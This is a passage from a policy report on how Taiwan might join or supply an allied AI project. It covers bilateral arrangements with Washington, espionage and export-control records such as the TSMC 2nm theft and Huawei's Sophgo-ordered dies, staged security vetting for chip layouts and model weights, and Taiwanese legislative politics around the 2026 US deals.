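The first step should be a joint statement that lists each duty Taiwan accepts, such as enforcing the project's export rules, next to what Taiwan receives for it, such as access to models or a place in the queue for finished accelerators. A statement in which Taiwan only endorses the members' principles would be one-sided. The United States cannot promise these benefits for the other members, so each member should send its own letter through its unofficial office in Taipei. Lai noted in February that Taiwan had signed arrangements with the United Kingdom on investment, digital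 trade and energy, and a digital trade agreement with Japan. New Zealand has had a free-trade agreement with Taiwan since 2013. Counting the United States, at least four of the nine founding countries that Forethought proposes have already signed economic agreements with Taiwan without recognising it.

Attendance should depend on the subject of each session. Taiwan's officials could take full part in sessions on chips, packaging and export enforcement, observe those on general policy, and leave before a vote on deploying a model. The founders should publish these rules in advance so that the host cannot decide attendance meeting by meeting, as seems to have happened in December 2025. Taiwan should send the same senior official to the project's meetings and the bilateral ones, so that one person can more easily trade a concession in one for a gain in the other. In 2026 its economy minister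 led the delegation to the EPPD, while a deputy minister from the digital ministry went to the June summit.

If AIT gives TECRO a draft after the members have settled it, Taiwan can only accept or refuse it. Taiwan should receive unclassified drafts on the same day as the members, and its written comments should go to every member in full. Otherwise the other members would get Washington's summary of Taiwan's views, with only the parts Washington chose to pass on. Classified drafts would need a separate security agreement.

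The most valuable term is a review date. The founders could agree that Taiwan becomes a full member 12 months after the project opens unless at least a third of the members object in writing. With seven members, as Pax Silica had at its launch, blocking Taiwan would take three objections, so the two that BowerGroupAsia's sources describe would not have been enough. A government that did not object could also truthfully tell Beijing that it had never voted to admit Taiwan.

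The rule has two drawbacks. Beijing would know the date and press members to object before it, so a longer wait would give it more time to find a third objector. Founders willing to accept such a rule might also be willing to admit Taiwan immediately, in which case the track would only delay the decision. The rule would be most useful where most members favour admitting Taiwan but none wants to propose it.

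The length of the wait should also take account of the American electoral calendar. The present administration leaves office in January 2029. If the project opened in the autumn of 2027, a 12-month review would come just before the presidential election, while an 18-month review would be handled by a new president who had not negotiated the terms. The founders might prefer a two-year period to give China time to apply, but that would expose Taiwan to the risk of a change of administration.

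### How a track fails

AIT and TECRO signed the first Pax Silica statement only 46 days after the declaration. Keeping up with the group afterwards is harder, because the EPPD normally meets once a year, while the group held two summits in its first seven months. In June, governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, with 35 signatories by ITIF's count, and no matching US–Taiwan text appears to have followed. If a project adopted new chip security rules a month after the yearly dialogue, Taiwan could wait 11 months for a formal chance to respond.

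Lai said in February that the two sides would prepare working groups, which could meet much more often. Their value would depend on how much they could decide. An allied project would need decisions on packaging capacity or export licences within weeks. Hammond-Chambers judges the January round "agenda-heavy but deliverable-light". Officials discussed seven areas, including undersea cables, satellites, critical minerals and drones. The item closest to building AI models was a plan for trusted collections of Traditional Chinese text for training language models.

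A faster bilateral channel still would not commit the other members. If an earthquake closed several of Taiwan's fabs and the project had to ration its remaining chips, the other eight founders could vote to take them for themselves. Taiwan might have a promise of help from Washington, but the other founders would not be breaking any promise to Taipei. The letters proposed above would reduce this problem, but eight letters with different wording would be harder to enforce than one charter. It would also be easier for Beijing to press the signatories one at a time to abandon their letters.

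The bilateral track's greatest weakness is that it depends on the American administration in office. The EPPD began under Trump, continued under Biden and resumed under Trump, so it has survived two changes of party. But no round took place in 2025, and the January 2026 round was the first since Trump's return to office. A joint statement has no term and no penalty for neglect, so a president who lost interest could let the meetings lapse without withdrawing.

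Taiwan loses more by staying on a separate bilateral track when the group is harder to abandon. A future president could abandon Pax Silica as easily as Taiwan's track, so signing it would protect Taiwan only a little better. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the next president abandons the group and, if the group survives, a 20% chance that the president drops Taiwan's track. A signatory would then have a 50% chance of keeping its place, and Taiwan would have a 40% chance of keeping its track (0.5 × 0.8). If the project rested on a treaty, the chance of abandonment might be only 10%. A member would then have a 90% chance of keeping its place, and Taiwan would have a 72% chance of keeping its track (0.9 × 0.8).

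A bilateral track that works can also remove the pressure to replace it with a seat for Taiwan. Members that receive Taiwan's chips, export enforcement and technical advice have little to gain from the dispute that a seat would cause. Taiwan has already been a "non-signatory participant" for longer than the Netherlands, the UAE or the EU waited between the first summit and signing. Taipei could protect itself by making one of its commitments temporary. For example, it might agree to approve 2 nm production abroad ahead of the N-2 schedule for two years, and renew the approval only if the review had taken place.

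## Checking secrecy and export controls

After settling Taiwan's status, the founders of an allied AI project would still have to decide what Taiwanese companies and officials may see. The project would need to protect its model weights, its chip designs, and its plans, such as when it will train or deploy a model. Taiwan would hold some of these secrets even if it never joined.

### What Taiwan would hold under each option

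TSMC cannot make a chip without the chip's complete layout. The Stimson Center notes that Taiwanese companies also turn layouts into masks. The design of every accelerator in the project would therefore be stored on computers in Taiwan. TSMC would know how many accelerators the project had ordered and when it wanted them, and a server maker such as Foxconn would know where the racks were going. A spy with the delivery schedules could estimate the size and date of the next training run without seeing any of the project's internal documents.

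The Pentagon already has this exposure, since American weapons use TSMC's chips. Taiwan's standing as a trusted supplier depends on its compliance with US export controls, according to *Beyond the Silicon Shield*.

| Option | Chip layouts and delivery schedules | Plans and policy papers | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply only | held by companies | none | none |
| Parallel track | held by companies | drafts on chips and export rules | none |
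| Seat under an agreed name | held by companies | whatever Taiwan needs in order to vote | none, unless it hosts a data centre |
| Founding seat | held by companies | all | an encrypted share, or a working copy if it hosts a data centre |

A thief could do little with one founder's encrypted share. A data centre in Taiwan would be a much bigger risk, because accelerators need the decrypted weights in memory to run a model.

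Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen design. A layout for a 3 nm accelerator is of limited use without a factory that can make it, and China's foundries are well behind TSMC. But anyone with enough accelerators could run a stolen copy of a model's weights, and two trillion weights at one byte each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### Spies in the government and the armed forces

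Taiwan's National Security Bureau, its main intelligence agency, counted 16 people prosecuted for spying for China in 2021, 10 in 2022 and 64 in 2024, the Taipei Times reported. Twenty-eight of the 64 were serving in the armed forces and 15 were veterans, according to Cheung's *Taiwan sees threefold surge in suspected Chinese espionage cases*. Prosecutors indicted 159 people from 2020 to April 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Majority of espionage cases involve active, ex-military personnel* (2025). No annual count after 2024 appears to be public. The rise could mean that China recruited more people, that investigators caught more of them, or both.

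Some cases involved people who had worked near the top of government. In June 2026 the High Court reduced the sentences of three former staff members of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which holds the presidency, for passing classified information to Chinese agents, and acquitted a fourth, according to Focus Taiwan's *3 ex-DPP staffers' China spying sentences reduced, 1 acquitted* (2026). The defendants included a former adviser in the president's office and a former aide to the foreign minister. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-DPP staffer receives 10 years for developing spy network for China* (2026) reports that in July the same court sentenced a former party staffer to ten years for recruiting two people to gather secrets. In September it sentenced a retired cabinet official to five years for trying to recruit three people, none of whom responded, according to The Tribune's *Taiwan court jails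 businessman for 10 years*.

In the armed forces, the bribes are often small. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that four soldiers, some of whom had guarded the president's office, took between $8,000 and $20,000 for internal documents between 2022 and 2024. The court jailed them for corruption, not espionage, because the documents were not formally classified. In April 2026 prosecutors indicted nine serving and former personnel, with ranks up to major, and an alleged accomplice. They say the accomplice lent money to officers who needed it, then coerced them into making videos "switching allegiance" to China (Hung and Lo, *Active, former military officers indicted for leaking intelligence to China*, 2026). That November, a court in Tainan sentenced a retired sergeant to six years for trying to build a network in the coast guard, a task Chinese contacts had first given him in 2008 (ABC Color,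 *Taiwán condena a 6 años de cárcel a un sargento retirado*, 2026).

The military has caught some spies itself. An internal screening exercise flagged a serving major, and investigators then traced the network behind him, according to Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2025). In April 2026, courts sentenced six people in that case to between four and a half and eight and a half years in prison, Focus Taiwan reported.

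Members of the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, think the punishments for leaking classified national security information are too light. They put the average sentence at 24.3 months, which they called 12.7 times shorter than in other democracies, the Taipei Times reported. That ratio implies an average of almost 26 years elsewhere, so they were probably comparing it with the gravest foreign cases. They also described military checkpoints and access controls as "effectively meaningless", which is a more serious complaint for an AI project. Defence Minister Wellington Koo replied that the ministry was improving internal security and had proposed heavier penalties, according to the Taipei Times.

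Fines and forfeited pensions deter less than they should because the state collects them slowly. A Control Yuan investigation found that courts had ordered 19 retired officers to repay NT$76 million in pensions, but the government had recovered only a third by January 2025. Cases take one to three years to reach a final verdict, and by then most defendants have no property left to seize.

### The 2-nanometre case

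In August 2025 TSMC disclosed that it had found unauthorised activity during routine monitoring, and Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people over the suspected theft of trade secrets from TSMC's 2 nm process. Fortune (2025) reported that one had worked for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company among the world's largest makers of chipmaking machines. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Taiwan court hands out jail terms of up to 10 years* (2026).

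On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming, who had worked for both TSMC and Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison. Three TSMC engineers got terms of two, three and six years, and a Tokyo Electron employee got a suspended sentence. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million, or about $4.8 million according to Newsday (2026). Taiwan News reported that the court suspended enforcement of the fine for three years. The defendants could appeal. The case was the first against a company under the National Security Act's provisions on core key technologies, according to Focus Taiwan.

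TSMC noticed the leak itself, and the courts reached a verdict in under nine months. The company that stood to gain was Japanese, and Forethought wants Japan as a founder of the project, so the project would need to protect its secrets from its own members' companies as well as from China.

### What Taiwanese law covers

Taiwan's legislature added economic espionage to the National Security Act in 2022. Anyone who steals a trade secret in a core key technology for China or another hostile force faces five to twelve years in prison. Anyone who takes one for use outside Taiwan faces three to ten years, so the law could cover a case with a Japanese beneficiary. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, had 22 entries and included chip processes at 14 nm and below. An AI project's chip designs would probably count only if they contained a listed technology,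 and model weights trained abroad might not count. Taiwan would have to amend the list before it received either.

Taiwan requires people who work on core key technologies to get permission to visit mainland China only if government funding for the work exceeds a set threshold. The requirement lasts for three years after they leave the job. Most of TSMC's research is privately funded, so the company's own contracts would have to restrict its engineers' travel.

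Taiwanese law bars Chinese companies from operating in Taiwan without approval. In March 2025 investigators named 11 Chinese companies that they suspected of poaching engineers illegally. One was SMIC, which they said had set up behind a company registered in Samoa. The law does not stop engineers from moving to Shanghai for a better salary, unless they take protected secrets with them.

Officials appointed to posts that affect national security must pass a special background check, but private employers have much less power to investigate their staff. President Lai announced 17 measures against infiltration in March 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Exposes More PRC Military Infiltration Cases*. In a later report on seven convicted retired servicemen, the Control Yuan still called for stronger loyalty checks on serving personnel.

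No general agreement between AIT and TECRO on protecting classified information appears to be public. The United States has had one with South Korea since 1987 and with Japan since 2007. US law requires every buyer of US weapons to promise to guard them about as well as the United States would, so Taiwan already accepts this duty for its arms purchases. AIT and TECRO could sign a broader agreement.

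### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian research company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC said it had alerted the US Commerce Department after a customer ordered a chip resembling the processor. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain.

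American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so two million dies could make up to a million processors. That is ten times the number of accelerators in the cluster estimated earlier, although each 910C is much less powerful.

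The order was hard to overlook. A 12-inch wafer has room for about 77 dies of that size, so two million would take 26,000 wafers if every die worked, or 43,000 if 60% did. Few companies buy that many wafers of very large AI chips, and a foundry that asked where the chips would be installed might have found the real customer much sooner.

The United States restricted which advanced chips TSMC could sell to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo and related companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). Under a new rule the same month, chips made with advanced processes were presumed restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for them. In April, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion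 or more. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement.

Taiwan's export-control list did not include Huawei when TSMC made the dies. In June 2025 Taiwan's Trade Administration added 601 entities from several countries, including Huawei and SMIC, and Taiwanese companies now need a licence to sell them controlled goods. But listing companies by name would not have caught Sophgo, which was not on any such list when it placed its orders. Taiwan had also not finished its promised controls on AI servers and advanced chips by October 2026.

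### Judging the other members by the same standard

Companies from countries whose membership nobody questions have broken the same American rules.

| Company | Home country | Shipments without a licence | Penalty | Penalty ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | $126 million of chipmaking machines to SMIC, 2020–22 | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch | Germany | $72 million of sensors and software to Huawei, 2020–24 | $36 million | 0.5 |
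| Seagate | United States | $1.1 billion of disk drives to Huawei | $300 million | 0.3 |
| TSMC | Taiwan | over 2 million dies for Huawei, through Sophgo | none announced | unknown |

Applied Materials sent its machines through South Korea and argued that assembly there made them non-American, but the Commerce Department rejected that argument, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Bosch made unlicensed shipments to Huawei for four years before reporting itself (Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that Huawei's 910C contained South Korean memory from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as TSMC's dies, though some of the memory may have reached China before the United States restricted such sales.

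The American rules may also have had a gap. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Chinese companies may have bought these chips without licences for the previous 18 months, although Trump officials disagree about whether the gap existed (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)).

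TSMC's lapse helped China's AI industry more than Bosch's sensors did, but Taiwan's overall export record is not unusual. Customer checks there failed in much the same way as in other countries.

The risk of spying, however, would justify checking Taiwanese officials more closely than Canadian ones, provided that every member had to meet the same minimum. Taiwan is China's main intelligence target, and Chinese agents there share the language and can meet recruits who travel to the mainland for work. Other founders have had security problems too. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of classified American documents online and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. A Dutch court jailed a former ASML engineer in 2025 for passing chip information to Russia. Japan had no security clearances for economic secrets until a new law took effect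 in 2025.

### A vetting sequence

The founders could release information in stages, starting with what would do the least harm if stolen, and require each member to pass one stage before reaching the next.

| Information | Required first | How to verify | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layouts and delivery schedules | logs of who opens each file; a named final user for every large order of AI chips | outside audits; test orders from disguised customers | the foundry accepts a test order, or a project chip turns up in a rival's product |
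| Unclassified drafts | a short list of readers | small differences in wording between members' copies | a leak that matches one member's copy |
| Classified plans | an information agreement; clearances for named people, with checks on debts and travel to China | random rechecks; inspections of reading rooms by other members | an unreported contact, or a leak that runs for months |
| Encrypted share of the weights | secure hardware that needs several people to open it | surprise inspections | a missing record, or one person opening it alone |
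| Data centre with working weights | a cap on outgoing data; staff from several members | other members' hackers try to steal a dummy file | the dummy file gets out |

TSMC and the server makers would hold the layouts and schedules under every option, so the checks in the first row should go into the supply contracts even if Taiwan never joins. Disguised test orders address the Sophgo problem because they test whether a foundry questions a customer that is not on any list.

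The cap on outgoing data works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second, copying it would take 18 days, but the line could still carry a great deal of text. The cap matters in Taiwan because hacking is so common there. The National Security Bureau recorded 960 million attempted intrusions from China into critical infrastructure in 2025, and some attackers got in through subcontractors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China intensifies Cyber-Attacks on Taiwan as Energy Sector Sees Tenfold Spike* (2026). Most attempts are automated and fail, so the total is a poor measure of danger, but attackers could also get into a data centre through subcontractors.

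Every member will have some spies, so a single one should not count as a failure. The founders should ask how long a leak lasted, whether the member reported it within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, and whether it prosecuted anyone. By that standard, TSMC handled the 2 nm theft well. In the Sophgo case, TSMC reported the problem but had already made a huge number of dies, so it would have failed on customer checks. Taiwan would have failed the test for classified plans, because the soldiers who sold documents from the president's office took payments over about two years.

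A member that fails a check should lose access to that class of information until it fixes the fault, but it should keep its vote and shares. If it lost those too, members would have a reason to hide leaks, and Beijing could remove Taiwan from the project by exposing one of the spies it has placed there. On its present record, Taiwan could receive unclassified drafts immediately, and classified plans after an information agreement and perhaps a year of checks. It should wait much longer for a data centre that holds working model weights.

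## Winning consent in Taiwan

Even after settling Taiwan's name, legal form and security checks, the project's founders would need Taiwan's consent, which President Lai's government cannot give alone. His Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) runs the cabinet, but the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together outvote it in the legislature. How those two parties treated the January and February 2026 deals with Washington is the best available guide to how they would treat an AI project.

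### Who has to agree

The president directs foreign policy, and the cabinet negotiates agreements and sends them to the legislature. In January 2024 the KMT won 52 of the legislature's 113 seats, the DPP 51 and the TPP eight. Two independents usually vote with the KMT. A budget motion in January 2026 passed by 58 votes to 49, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature votes to review 2.4% of gov't budget* (2026). The DPP needs six more votes for a majority, so it could pass an AI agreement with the TPP's support and no votes from the KMT.

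The cabinet can also obstruct the legislature. Premier Cho Jung-tai has refused to countersign several laws that the opposition passed, and in August opposition lawmakers responded by speeding up a motion to condemn him, as Focus Taiwan's *Opposition fast‑tracks condemnation motion against premier* (2026) reports. If the legislature passed its own law to accompany an AI agreement, such as one limiting which factories could move abroad, Cho might refuse to countersign that too.

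TSMC would have to agree to anything that affected its orders. The government's National Development Fund owns about 6.4% of the company and fills one of its ten board seats, while foreign investors own more than 70%. Taipei therefore can't direct TSMC by voting its shares. The government's power over the company comes from regulation, since the economy ministry approves large investments abroad and issues export licences.

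### Which agreements need a vote

Taiwan's Conclusion of Treaties Act requires the cabinet to send binding agreements on important matters to the legislature. The act covers the February trade agreement but not the January investment memorandum, which is non-binding. Lai and Huang (2026) report in *Cabinet to seek cross-party support for U.S. trade pact, MOU* that the cabinet promised to send the memorandum anyway.

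| Arrangement | Likely step in Taipei |
|---|---|
| Supply contract with TSMC | no vote; ministry approval if it involves new plants abroad |
| Non-binding statement, such as the one on Pax Silica | no vote required |
| Binding agreement between AIT and TECRO | legislative approval |
| Seat in a project with duties and shares | legislative approval, money from the budget and probably changes to other laws |

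According to *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (Chung and Ho, 2026), a treaty that lawmakers reject or amend goes back to the cabinet, which may have to renegotiate it. Wu Szu-yao, a DPP legislator, told the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, that lawmakers could add comments and resolutions to the trade agreement but could not change its text directly. In practice, under both accounts, the opposition can either accept the deal with its complaints attached or send the negotiators back to Washington.

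The way the legislature reviews a deal can cause a dispute. In 2013 a KMT government signed a services trade agreement with Beijing, and the parties agreed to vote on it article by article. The following March a KMT committee chairman declared the review complete because it had passed its three-month limit. Students occupied the legislature in what became the Sunflower movement, and the agreement never took effect. NOWnews reported in February that the opposition might demand the same article-by-article review of the American deal.

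Political agreements with Beijing now need much more support. Three-quarters of legislators must attend and three-quarters of those present must approve, which means at least 64 votes. More than half of all eligible voters must then approve the agreement in a referendum. That would take almost 10 million votes, compared with the 5.6 million that won Lai the presidency. Forethought's plan would invite China and "Chinese Taipei" into the same project, so opponents could claim that these rules applied. The claim looks weak, because nobody treats Taiwan's membership of the WTO alongside China as a cross-strait agreement, but it would give them grounds for delay.

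### Three parties on American technology deals

The DPP presents technology agreements with Washington as a way to depend less on China. On 3 February 2026, a week after AIT and TECRO signed the Pax Silica statement, Lai asked whether Taiwan wanted to keep working with the United States, Japan and Europe "or again lock ourselves into China", according to a Reuters report in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. He pointed out that the economy had grown faster under the DPP than under the previous KMT government, which signed a major trade deal with Beijing. The comparison gives the DPP too much credit, because worldwide demand for AI chips explains much of the recent growth.

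The KMT wants to deal with both Washington and Beijing. On the day Lai spoke, its deputy chairman, Hsiao Hsu-tsen, was in Beijing for a think-tank exchange with the Communist Party on subjects that included AI. Hsiao said the two sides should cooperate "to earn money from the world" and not let foreign countries exploit Taiwan and hollow it out. But in June the KMT speaker of the legislature, Han Kuo-yu, went to Capitol Hill to seek support for a bill against double taxation, as Focus Taiwan's *Han Kuo-yu meets U.S. House speaker, seeks support for double-tax relief bill* (2026) reports. The party has mostly objected to the price of the American deals, not to dealing with the United States.

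The KMT's chairwoman, Cheng Li-wun, criticized the terms the day after the January memorandum. She said Taiwan had paid "a heavy price" for the same 15% tariff as Japan and South Korea, and that moving 40% of its chip supply chain to the United States could hollow out the country, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT calls for legislative review of Taiwan-U.S. trade agreements* (2026).

The TPP accepts the aim but criticizes the secrecy and the use of public money. In the same week it called the credit guarantees "using taxpayers' money to subsidize U.S. industrial policy" and said the funds should strengthen Taiwan's power grid. *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal* (Wang, 2026) reports that in February the party said it had long supported closer economic ties with Washington and promised a "rational review" of the trade agreement, but complained that the cabinet had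 not briefed lawmakers at any stage.

So far, the complaint about taxpayers' money has more force as a matter of principle than because of the amount committed. The guarantees come in five phases, and the first has a fund of $1.25 billion, the cabinet said in 聯合新聞網's *301關稅15%不疊加、ART與台積電 政院關鍵問答一次看*. If each of the other four adds as much, the fund will reach $6.25 billion, or 2.5% of the $250 billion it could eventually back. The public's loss would be much larger only if many borrowers defaulted at once, as they might in a slump in AI spending.

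### The 2026 deals in the legislature

The legislature has neither voted on nor amended either deal, because the cabinet had still not submitted them by late November. The review had looked imminent in February. The Liberty Times reported that KMT legislator Lai Shih-pao promised not to delay it and that the KMT caucus asked for an economic impact assessment, public hearings and support for affected industries. In its release on the agreement, the KMT also raised food safety and the jobs of car and farm workers. Deputy Speaker Johnny Chiang had already said the legislature would play the "bad cop", according to TVBS News' *Opposition fires warning shot on Taiwan-U.S. trade pact* (2026).

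Chung and Ho's sources expected committees to start work on 12 March and the opposition to approve the agreement with non-binding resolutions. Washington had just raised its tariff on South Korea from 15% to 25% because the Korean parliament was slow to ratify a similar deal. The main dispute over principle was about the clause on spending at least 3% of GDP on defence, which the KMT called interference in Taiwan's budget.

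The US Supreme Court then struck down the reciprocal tariffs. On 3 March Cho said that his government was waiting for official notice from Washington about the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). In April the TPP proposed extending the legislative session to 31 July, partly to leave time for the two texts, and the motion went straight to a second reading (聯合新聞網's *ART、MOU 尚未送審 立院本會期擬延會至7月31日*). Cho still had not sent the texts on 6 October, when he told lawmakers that he would send both once Washington finished its investigation into excess manufacturing capacity.

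The cabinet's reason for delay is sensible, since lawmakers could hardly judge a 15% ceiling while the tariff beneath it had no legal basis. But delay also suits the cabinet, because much of the bargain is going ahead without a vote. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin counts about $200 billion in American pledges by TSMC since Trump returned to office and another $55 billion in intended investment by other chip and server companies, 聯合新聞網 reported in October. Together these exceed the $250 billion that Taiwan promised, so companies will already have met the target on paper by the time lawmakers review it.

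Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun expects Washington's final report in January or February 2027. The United States has kept the option of a 25% tariff if it is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments, although Cheng is confident of 15%, according to 聯合新聞網's *預期美301調查明年初定案*. The possibility of a higher tariff makes any amendment risky. Even after approval, the legislature would have to change Taiwan's tariff law before promises such as duty-free American cars could take effect, Kung told Newtalk.

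If the texts arrive in mid-March 2027 and the three-month limit applies, lawmakers would have until mid-June, or mid-September with the one extension the rules allow. By contrast, the first agreement under the US–Taiwan trade initiative cleared committee within about a week in July 2023, when the DPP had a majority. However, lawmakers adopted a KMT proposal telling the government to consult them and outside experts before completing the remaining talks, the Taipei Times reported.

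The defence budget shows how the opposition treats a bill that is an American priority. On 23 January the KMT and TPP blocked review of a special budget of NT$1.25 trillion ($39.6 billion), a day after AIT's director in Taipei remarked that "freedom is not free" (Focus Taiwan's *Legislature blocks special defense budget review despite U.S. pressure* (2026)). The KMT asked whether the US Congress would ever pass an eight-year "blank-cheque budget". In May the two parties passed NT$780 billion, 38% less than proposed, after a 162-day standoff that exposed divisions within the KMT (Bruyas's *Taiwan passes US$24.8B defense bill after 162-day standoff* (2026)).

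Lawmakers made exceptions for urgent deals, though. In March the TPP moved to let the cabinet sign three American arms offers, including one for Javelin missiles, before lawmakers had approved the money. The motion advanced without a vote, according to the Liberty Times. The legislature might similarly authorise Taiwan to join an AI project provisionally by a set date, on condition that the cabinet reported back and the full review followed.

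### What the November elections changed

In the local elections of 28 November, the DPP won 10 of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties, up from five in 2022, and the KMT fell from 14 to 11, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan's ruling party secures decade-best result in local polls, opposition retains Taipei* (2026). An independent won the remaining city. The KMT kept Taipei and New Taipei but lost Taichung, where its candidate was Chiang, the deputy speaker who had promised to play the bad cop. Early counts suggested that the DPP would win the most votes across Taiwan for the first time since 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026).

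The balance in the legislature is almost unchanged. Taichung's new mayor, Ho Hsin-chun, was a DPP legislator when she entered the race, so her district may need a by-election. The TPP won no city or county. Ann Kao, who won Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, for the party in 2022, has since left it and won re-election as an independent (ABC Color's *El opositor KMT retiene alcaldías de Taipéi y Nuevo Taipéi* (2026)). The TPP's influence now rests almost entirely on its eight legislators, who could cooperate with the government to show results or oppose it more loudly to stand out.

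Candidates mostly argued about housing, welfare and local services, so the vote is weak evidence of voters' views on chips. It mainly affects the next presidential election, in January 2028, by strengthening Lai's case for a second term. The KMT has not chosen a candidate, but Han Kuo-yu and Taipei's mayor, Chiang Wan-an, are among the possibilities.

### Trust in Washington and the fear of hollowing out

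Trust in the United States was falling before the 2026 deals. In the American Portrait surveys of roughly 1,200 adults by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research institute, the share who agreed that the United States keeps its word fell from about 45% in 2021 to about 34% in 2023. Fewer than a tenth said the same of China. These figures predate Trump's return to office, and people who distrust Washington don't necessarily oppose a deal with it, since their doubts about American promises might make them want a written agreement more.

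No public poll appears to have asked about a seat in an allied AI project, and the answer would depend heavily on the wording. "Should Taiwan help to govern the most advanced AI alongside other democracies?" would probably attract a large majority. "Should Taiwan spend public money to join a US-led AI project as Chinese Taipei?" might not. Before treating public support as settled, the founders should want a poll that puts each question to half the sample.

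Taiwanese politicians warned of "hollowing out" before TSMC built in Arizona, when factories were moving to mainland China. The DPP used the phrase against the KMT's deals with Beijing, and the KMT now uses it against the DPP's deals with Washington. The phrase is hard to apply to TSMC, because on the earlier projections the company would more than double its capacity in Taiwan at 3 nm and newer by 2030, even as its plants abroad took some of the island's share.

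The fear makes more sense when it concerns engineers and future chipmaking processes. A new plant abroad needs experienced engineers from Taiwan, and once a research team moves, the next process might start abroad too. The TPP's complaint also points to a cause within Taiwan. If power shortages prevent companies from expanding at home, fabs will leave even without American pressure.

### What Taiwan would ask for

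Any government in Taipei would want a name it had agreed to. In June the legislature's finance committee froze almost a quarter of Taiwan's proposed 2026 donation to the Asian Development Bank to protest the bank's change to Taiwan's name 40 years earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature freezes part of Taiwan's ADB donation over designation* (2026). A modest name that Taipei had negotiated would be easier to defend at home than a better one that other members could change. Washington also cares about wording. *Lai* (Lin, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Jacob Helberg made Taiwan's signature of the Pax Silica declaration depend partly on agreeing a text that "lends itself well to them signing".

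Access to the project's models would fill a gap in Taiwan's AI programme. Alongside its Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects, the government has a national collection of text for training models in Traditional Chinese. More than 200 agencies had contributed 1.1 billion tokens, or fragments of text, by early 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Promotes Strategic Alignment for AI Development Amid Deepening Digital Cooperation*. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 14,000 times as many. Taiwan's collection is useful for adapting a model to local language and law, but not for building a frontier model from scratch. TAIDE, the government-backed language model, started from Meta's models for the same reason. Taipei would therefore gain most from the right to adapt the project's models and run them under its own control.

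Taiwan should be more cautious about asking for data centres. The 100,000-accelerator cluster estimated earlier would draw about 0.3 gigawatts, less than 1% of Taiwan's peak demand of roughly 40 gigawatts, but a site ten times as large would take more than 7%. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 and imports nearly all its fuel. Some of its long-term gas contracts are with Qatar, and the state oil company wants to replace part of that supply with gas from the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (2026) reports that voters backed a return to nuclear power in a referendum on 28 November, according to provisional results, and that supporters had cited AI's demand for electricity. But Libnanews' *Taïwan : le Kuomintang conserve Taipei, le parti présidentiel gagne du terrain* notes that the question named no plant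 or restart date. Reserved computing time in Japan or the United States would serve Taiwan better for several years, and would remain available during a blockade if Taiwanese users could still connect to it.

On security, the parties agree more than their budget fights suggest. After Trump and Xi met in May, the KMT and TPP jointly demanded a report from Cho and warned that Taiwan could become a bargaining chip and that supply chains might move away from it. The TPP separately called on Washington to respect the Taiwan Relations Act, the three communiqués and the Six Assurances, 聯合新聞網 reported. An assurance that Washington would not negotiate Taiwan's membership with Beijing would address the fear of becoming a bargaining chip. The founders could give this assurance more easily than a promise to fight, because it would commit the United States to much less.

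The hardest request would be a limit on moving fabs, because the project would want backup capacity abroad and Taiwan's legislators would want proof that the industry was staying. A guarantee that 80% of TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and newer would remain in Taiwan might satisfy both for a while. Even in the fast case described earlier, only 17% would be abroad in 2030. The economy ministry expects the American share alone to reach 20% by 2036, so with Japan's plants included, overseas capacity would probably reach the limit in the early 2030s. The founders could accept the guarantee until then and review it later. In return, Taipei might relax the N-2 rule for particular plants.

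### How consent could fail

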